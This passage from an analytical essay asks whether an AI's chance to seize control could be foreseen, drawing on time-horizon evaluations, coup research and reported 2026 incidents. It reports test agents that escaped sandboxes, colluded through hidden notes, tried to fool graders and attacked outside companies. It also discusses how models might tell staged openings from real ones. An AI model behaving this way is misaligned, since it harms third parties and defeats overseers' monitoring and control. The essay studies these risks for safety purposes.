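The reactor supports Yudkowsky's case less than it seems to, because a sudden event may still be predictable. Enrico Fermi's team counted neutrons as they added layers of graphite and uranium, and worked out in advance roughly which layer would start the chain reaction. They could do this because they had a theory connecting the neutron count to the threshold. Nobody has a comparable theory connecting test scores to an AI system's chance of taking control, so steady growth in ability supports a forecast only if the fourth premise is also true.

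Gradual progress may also fail to keep power spread out, contrary to Barnett's expectation. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. It argued that even then there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one AI project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world.

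Kokotajlo's evidence came mainly from warfare. He claimed that several times in the past three hundred years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years. No state ever got thirty years ahead of its rivals, since they copied one another. But if progress were ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of four months to three years would give the same advantage that a thirty-year lead would have given then.

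A company could build such a lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, because every company can use whatever is public, so the one with the most secrets is ahead. Kokotajlo expected secrets to leak only a little faster than they do now, because leaks depend on people and institutions that AI would not speed up much. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its own atomic bomb.

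One step in his arithmetic is generous. He imagines the leading project six months ahead and compares this to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. If progress were ten to a hundred times faster than it was then, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, and would reach 30 years only if progress were at least sixty times faster. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a real lead in 2026, when it found that the best models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. A lead of four to seven months would equal 33 to 58 years at a hundred times the Industrial Revolution's speed, but only about 3 to 6 years at ten times.

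Kokotajlo's argument is a better objection to Barnett's confidence in competition than to the claim that the chance could be foreseen. An observer could, in principle, track both the pace of progress and how far ahead the leader is. The lead would be harder to track than the pace, because Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to "go quiet" and keep their discoveries to themselves.

Even if people saw a gradual shift coming, they might have little time to respond. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine a century of technological progress compressed into ten years. At that speed the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Institutions would not speed up to match. In 2020 American regulators held a key meeting on approving a COVID vaccine almost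 a month after its makers announced the trial results, possibly because the law required public notice of the meeting. A year's warning would be much less useful in such a decade than it is now.

### Whether people will measure it

AI evaluators already use a measure that seems suited to foreseeing an AI's decisive chance. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. If time horizons grow at a steady rate, anyone can extrapolate the trend to predict future ones.

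AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, applies the idea to hacking. The tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

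AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Leaving any single model out of the February estimate would have shifted it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but this check could not show whether the next models would follow the trend.

The new models also reached the limit of the test. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. With a cap on how much text a model could process per task, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

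METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had the same trouble with software tasks. It once estimated that time horizons doubled every 7 months, but its 2026 update found much faster growth, according to *METR Time Horizons*. AISI calculates from METR's results that the doubling time since late 2024 has been 4.2 months. By May 2026 METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations of public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set.

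So evaluators noticed rapid growth and built harder tests in response. But each test stopped distinguishing between models just as the models became more capable, and a new one takes time to build.

People outside the companies also depend on what the companies choose to show them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR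 had found most useful.

Few people had forecast an acceleration of this size. In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether progress was speeding up. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Zvi adds that the acceleration is clear only when one counts models Anthropic had not released. Someone looking only at public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos.

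A company's own assessment is not a reliable substitute. In May METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later METR concluded that AI was already speeding up research to that degree.

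The third premise is therefore true in a weak form. Somebody is measuring the growth of AI's abilities, but often late, and in the most important cases only with a company's permission.

### Whether the measures track the chance of success

Coup forecasters can test their models against several hundred attempts. No AI takeover has happened, so evaluators have to estimate the chance of one from AI systems' performance on tasks, with no cases to check their reasoning against.

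Even the scale of the measurements is uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady doubling in the length of tasks that models can do need not mean steady gains in ability, so a forecaster who extends the trend may misjudge how much more progress would make a model dangerous.

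The tests also favour work that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Taking control of a country would surely depend on judgement about people, including whom to deceive and when to act, so progress in coding may overstate progress towards a takeover.

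Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks also exaggerate what AI does in ordinary work. He compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that models complete much shorter tasks in real work, which is messier, than the benchmarks suggest. The length of task that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. METR concedes that the index behind its estimate for Anthropic covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the improvement.

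Other errors make AI look weaker than it is. AISI's cap on the text a model may process lowers its scores, and AISI has since reported that raising such caps changes how fast the frontier appears to move. A model may also improve between releases. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview on two simulated company networks, and only the later version completed both, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts on one and 3 of 10 on the other. The networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them. AISI says it cannot tell from its evidence how the same skills would work against defended systems, or when AI will reach any particular threshold.

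An AI's chance of taking control also depends on the defenders. Security teams can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker finds them. If they keep pace, a model's time horizon can double repeatedly while its chance of taking control hardly changes. That chance may also rise in a year when test scores are flat, if the defenders fall behind.

Some AI safety researchers expect a better warning than test scores. Companies release a series of models, each a little more capable than the last and with more freedom to act. The researchers expect that if these models tended to work against their users, visible failures would grow in scale long before any model could take over. The incidents with AI agents in 2026 are some evidence for this. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a system capable of planning a takeover has reason not to fail visibly beforehand. Even if the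 researchers are right, visible failures are better evidence of what models tend to do than of whether they could take over.

The fourth premise is therefore the weakest. The measures probably rise with the chance of success over several years, since a system that cannot break into an undefended network is unlikely to overpower a government. But nobody knows what chance of success a given score corresponds to.

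### Seizures of power by people using AI

Some of the conditions would be easier to watch if people used AI to seize power than if an AI seized it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators depend on others, since soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can resign or leak. The report identifies three ways in which AI far more capable than today's could remove this check.

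Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could build systems that appear to serve the state but are secretly loyal to one person. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that outperforms human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design. These routes could combine, for instance if the head of an AI company used obedient systems to build secret loyalties into the next generation of models, and the army later bought those models.

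A parliament could watch for much of this. It can find out whether military robots take orders from a single person, whether the army buys its AI from one supplier or several, and whether anyone at a company can use its strongest model without monitoring. These are facts about contracts and chains of command, which are easier to establish than a model's hidden aims. Forethought recommends rules on these points, such as requiring orders to go through several officials so that no individual controls enough military AI to stage a coup.

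Other conditions would be harder to see. Building an army now takes many people a long time, so people would notice a private force well before it could challenge the state. But Forethought thinks AI could design weapons and robots could build them quickly and in secret. Auditors might fail to find an AI's secret loyalty, especially if the company had much better AI than they did. At the time of the report, no rule required American companies to disclose what their internal models could do, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly in tests.

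Past coups are some guide here, because the plotters would be human and their motives familiar. Coups have been very rare in mature democracies, partly because soldiers there expect one another to obey the law, but automated armies could make that record a poor guide. In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the report, says a plotter might need few supporters. If a tenth of the military's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter, and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis, that could be enough. A decisive shift in power might therefore be smaller than the first premise suggests, whether a person or an AI system benefited from it.

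### A period and not a date

Suppose that all four premises are true, and that a decisive defection opportunity could first arise when time horizons are between 16 and 1,024 times as long as they are now, which is 4 to 10 doublings. This range is invented, but the real threshold is at least as uncertain. The opportunity could first arise in 32 to 80 months if horizons double every 8 months, or in 19 to 47 months if they double every 4.7 months. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026, and within months new models had outpaced both rates. Such a forecast can give a government reason to prepare within the next few years, but it is too imprecise to identify the year, let alone the day.

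Measurements are more reliable for showing that the period has not begun. A model that fails simple hacking tasks and loses track of any job longer than an hour could not take control of a country by itself, whatever its goals. Evaluators could say this confidently of the models of 2023. They lose that confidence once models pass the hardest tests available, even though passing does not show that a takeover would succeed. The start of the period will therefore probably look like a time when evaluators can no longer rule out a takeover.

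Once the period begins, the openings would probably recur, so a later model might use one even if an earlier model did not. Companies release new models every few months, and the same trends, such as growing abilities and wider access to important systems, would give each generation a chance at least as good as the last, unless defences improved faster.

The companies do control when they retire or retrain a model. A model that expected its developers to replace it, or to change its goals, would, like Caesar in 49 BC, have to act soon or lose its chance. It might act on a 10 per cent chance of success if it expected never to have a better one. Developers could therefore watch a model most closely in the weeks before they planned to retire or retrain it. An attempt at such odds would usually fail, and would warn people that the period had begun.

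## The argument that it would be an accident nobody foresaw

Someone who expects an AI's decisive chance to come as a surprise can grant that AI is growing steadily more powerful. Companies test their models and fix the weaknesses they find, so the argument concerns what they miss:

1. Developers close most of the openings they foresee.
2. The openings that remain come from errors and coincidences.
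3. Nobody can list those errors and coincidences beforehand.

If all three are true, a decisive defection opportunity would come from a combination of mistakes that nobody had imagined. Gartzke makes a similar argument about wars. As the calculation with twenty openings showed, surprises can account for most successes even when a government foresees most of the openings.

Some evidence on the second premise comes from 2026, when AI agents at two companies broke into outside organisations' computers during tests. The agents were trying to pass the tests, not to take control of a state or of humanity, but the incidents show how an opening that nobody intended comes about.

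### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's computers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and relied on sealing the agents off from the internet.

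The seal had a gap because the agents could fetch software from a server inside OpenAI that could reach the internet. Some agents got out through a flaw in the server that its maker did not know about. Agents had also discovered that they could leave one another notes on the server. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI reports that by 13 July, agents had run commands in 41 places on Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

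A fault in the test led the agents to attack. The test included 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, and some are probably impossible. Agents with a hopeless task looked for ways to cheat, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed in their notes came from those 198. METR concluded that most of the attackers wanted information about the program that would mark their work, because they thought it would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats. OpenAI had set up no such check. Two days before the attack, the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, and they could simply have handed them in.

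The attack also ended partly by luck. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

All this supports the second premise. OpenAI calls the attack the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", meaning the impossible tasks, models that persisted for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goal. But it is hard to accept that the attack was entirely unexpected. On 8 May an agent stuck on a task tried to reach the internet through the same server and failed. By 26 May others had succeeded, and around then an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that nobody needed to stop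 the test. On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day agents were leaving notes again by a different method.

These signs stand out in hindsight, and OpenAI's staff saw them among many other alerts. Still, the staff had found a serious breach of the same server three days before agents began to get out through it again. Axios titled its 2026 report *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. People had warnings about this kind of event and about the place where it happened, but they did not know about the particular flaw.

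A lasting condition also contributed to the accident. During training, models sometimes earned rewards after probing their surroundings for shortcuts, and OpenAI found that this probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. An agent with that habit will try many routes. On 19 July, agents from a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the server. The substitution test therefore suggests that, without the particular flaw of early July, other agents would probably have broken out through another gap, though perhaps not into Hugging Face.

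### Anthropic's open door

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records and found three breaches that nobody there had known about, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

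The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises, they could get online without escaping from anything.

| Model | Coincidence or error, besides the open connection | What the model did |
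|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional company shared its name with a real website | Attacked the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | The exercise mentioned a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour |
| An unreleased research model (one run) | The model could not reach its intended target | Scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application |

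Anthropic mentions no earlier warning about the open connection, and the two organisations it could reach had not noticed the breaches. Like the rotten beams under the balcony, the fault surprised everyone, though an ordinary inspection would have revealed it. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, would have helped.

The third premise is therefore true of the details. Nobody would have listed a fictional company that happened to share a real one's name. But "a test environment that people believe is sealed turns out to have a way out" describes the incidents at both companies, and anyone could have listed that. Whether these accidents were foreseeable depends on how specifically we describe them, as it did with the fall of the Roman Republic.

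### Whether developers close the openings they know about

The events at OpenAI count against the first premise. Staff knew by 5 July that agents could take over the server, and two days later the tests were running again with a repaired server.

Closing an opening can make a test less useful, because agents need software packages to do realistic work and a test with all the safeguards on would understate what a model can do. OpenAI says its controls balanced security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Competition presumably adds to the pressure, since a company that stops testing for a month loses ground to rivals that continue. OpenAI does not give competition as its reason for restarting so quickly, so any role it played in this case is a guess.

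The repairs were also too narrow. OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found, and the agents found another in the same software within days. An AI's decisive chance could likewise come through a weakness that developers knew about and thought they had fixed.

A serious incident changes this for a while. After 20 July OpenAI removed the server from its research environment, blocked ExploitGym and shut down the whole family of research models involved. If it had done the same on 5 July, the agents would have had no tests to cheat on.

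### Whether any one error would matter

Suppose the people who run AI systems make 1,000 errors a year that leave something unguarded. The share of these errors that would be enough for AI to take control permanently is tiny while AI is weak and grows with its advantage. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one in a year would be enough depends on this share as follows.

| Share of errors that would be enough | Chance of at least one such error in a year |
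|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | more than 99.9% |

In the first row, a takeover would be a freak event, and people who happened to avoid that one error would probably be safe for decades. In the last row, they would make about ten such errors a year, so avoiding one would leave nine. The takeover would then be a result of the shift in power, and accident would affect only when and how it happened. Running more copies of a model has the same effect, because more copies find more errors. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at about the same time, and only a small fraction of them found the notes.

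If the share rose tenfold each year, from the first row to the last, there would be a 90 per cent chance that the first sufficient error came in the third or fourth year. A forecaster who could measure the share could therefore predict the period without knowing anything about the error. Nobody can measure it yet, for the same reason that nobody can convert a model's test scores into a probability of taking control.

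The argument for accident also has trouble when the AI is weak. A mistake that gave such an AI a decisive chance would have to be enormous, such as handing it a country's weapons with no means of taking them back. Many people would have to approve that, and some would object. So the argument works best between these extremes, when mistakes of an ordinary size would be enough but are still rare. If the share grows tenfold a year, that period lasts a year or two. If it grows tenfold a month, the period lasts only weeks, and people might well be surprised by something that had become almost certain.

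People can also make fewer mistakes. If they cut the number of errors to a tenth whenever AI's advantage made each one ten times as dangerous, the total risk would hardly change. The searches and repairs of July and August were a step in that direction, but both companies carried them out only after agents had broken into other people's systems.

### Who fails to see it coming

Developers, outsiders and the AI itself know different things, so an opening may surprise some of them and not others. People within one company can also know different things. A team at OpenAI saw the agents' notes in May and the staff on call saw them again in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp that the notes existed or what they meant. On 17 July, after Hugging Face announced that an unknown attacker had broken in, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer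 to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI took three more days to find evidence that its own agents were the attackers.

Outsiders know only what companies tell them, and early accounts can be wrong. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the agents had been looking for answers to their test. METR corrected this four weeks later, after OpenAI had given METR's investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, which they regard as a serious limitation.

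The agents often failed to foresee their own opportunities. The virtual machines they worked on sometimes restarted without warning, and the agents hoped that a restart would let them swap a hard test program for an easier one they had prepared. One agent predicted the next wave of restarts from very little evidence and told the others to get ready, but it was wrong. METR describes how a large wave then caught them off guard around midnight on 11 July. They had prepared for a restart without knowing when it would come, much as the Bolsheviks had prepared for a crisis without knowing when it would come before Kerensky sent cadets to close their newspapers.

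Who sees the opening affects what the AI is likely to do. If developers see it and the AI does not, they can close it, or leave it in place under guard as a test. If both see it, the AI may act early when the developers try to close it, as the general did when the president trained his guard. If neither sees it, the AI stumbles on it while doing something else, as Anthropic's models did, and acts on whatever habits it has. An opening that only the AI sees is the most dangerous, because the AI can wait and prepare. People would probably call the result an accident, even though the AI had planned it.

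### Whether failed attempts would come first

If AI systems took accidental openings as they came, their failed attempts would give people a warning. An AI that acts whenever it has a 5 per cent chance of success will fail 19 times, on average, before it succeeds, whereas one that waits for a 90 per cent chance will probably succeed at its first attempt. Early warning therefore depends mainly on how patient the AI is.

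The agents of July 2026 were impatient and fairly open about what they were doing. METR found that they put great effort into deceiving the automatic marker but only rarely wrote about hiding from people. Each had a limited budget for its task, and so a limited time to act. When coordinating agents wanted to try an experiment that might ruin the task of the agent running it, they looked for agents with little budget left. A system that expected to run for years would have less reason to hurry.

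Somebody also has to notice the warning. Anthropic's earliest breach went undetected for about three months, and OpenAI did not stop the behaviour that one of its teams had seen in May. People cannot count on other AI systems to tell them. METR searched its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did. Publishing a failure can warn other companies, though. Anthropic found its own breaches only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

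AI systems may also learn from early attempts. OpenAI trained the research model partly during the weeks when agents could leave notes and reach the internet, and by July the model readily did both. This may be a small-scale version of how Sulla's march on Rome set a precedent for later generals.

### Whether an AI could tell a real opening from a staged one

Developers can stage an opening, for example by leaving a fake way out of a test, and watch what a model does. The result is good evidence only if the model cannot tell that the opening is fake. In Anthropic's incidents, the models mistook real systems for fake ones.

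All three models saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four runs but carried on, in two of them because it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The research model had already broken in when it concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that the newest model behaved best, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

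If a model cannot tell staged openings from real ones, its behaviour in tests is a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere, which helps evaluators. But a model that assumes everything is staged may do real harm because it believes nobody can get hurt, and the more openings developers stage, the more reason it has to assume this.

Staging many openings could nevertheless deter a model that was waiting for a real one. Suppose developers stage 1,000 openings for every real one, and a model recognises the real one but mistakes one staged opening in 100 for real. It will judge 11 openings to be real and be right about one of them. To be 90 per cent sure that an opening was real, it would have to mistake no more than one staged opening in 9,000.

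The third premise is a serious problem for this method because developers can stage only the openings they have thought of. If the real one comes from a coincidence nobody imagined, it will not resemble any of the thousand staged ones, and a clever model might conclude that something so untidy must be genuine. The models of 2026 do not seem to reason this way reliably, since Mythos 5 treated a correct date as proof of a simulation, but more capable models might. Developers can partly address this by copying real accidents, and the six runs at Anthropic would be better templates than anything an evaluator is likely to invent.

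### What good behaviour in small openings is worth

Most openings that developers can stage convincingly are small. A model may believe that it could steal a password, but it should doubt that it could take over the world. Carlsmith gives a way to think about whether its behaviour in the first case is a guide to the second. In his account, an AI's choice to seek power depends on its chance of success and on four things about its motives, namely how much it values the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how much it minds failing, and how content it is with the best permitted course. One can write this roughly as

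p × (V − D) − (1 − p) × F > S

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the power, D is the dislike of the means, F is the cost of failure and S is the value of behaving as people intend. The AI goes ahead if the left side is larger.

Suppose that for some AI V is 100, D is 60, F is 200 and S is 20. With an even chance of success the left side is −80, so the AI refuses, and it keeps refusing until p passes about 92 per cent. Developers could offer it ten thousand opportunities with even odds and see it refuse every time. It would still take the first one with a 95 per cent chance, even if it had not been pretending in any of the tests.

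Carlsmith adds that an AI able to take over the world in many ways could choose one it did not mind much, so its scruples about means would also restrain it less. He thinks that people should try to avoid giving any AI such an advantage and may well be able to. Scruples and fear of failure would still restrain an AI with fewer options.

Test statistics cannot show how a model would behave if it had a decisive chance to seize power. If a model behaves well in 100,000 independent tests, evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about 3 in 100,000 opportunities of the same kind. That figure does not apply to a decisive chance, because the stakes and the odds of success would be different.

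Good behaviour is better evidence when the model expects to succeed and still refuses, because fear of failure cannot then explain it. There was a little evidence of this kind in July. An agent with access to someone's email credentials considered writing to a real researcher to ask for data, and asked the other agents first. One objected that this would deceive a person outside the test, and the first agent dropped the idea. But both were working among agents that were breaking into a company. METR counted 533 agents on the message board before the attack, and more than 90 per cent of them went on to join it, although agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

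Bad behaviour in a small opening is a stronger signal, since an AI that breaks into a company for a test score has shown that its scruples are weak, though not that it wants power. The Decoder reports that METR thinks investigators should ask after any such incident whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, but METR's own investigation did not cover this. Circumstances clearly matter, since the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by as much as a hundredfold when OpenAI repeated the tests with the instructions and software that its customers' versions use. That is good news about the customers' versions, but an AI given a decisive opening by an unforeseen accident would be in circumstances that no test had reproduced.
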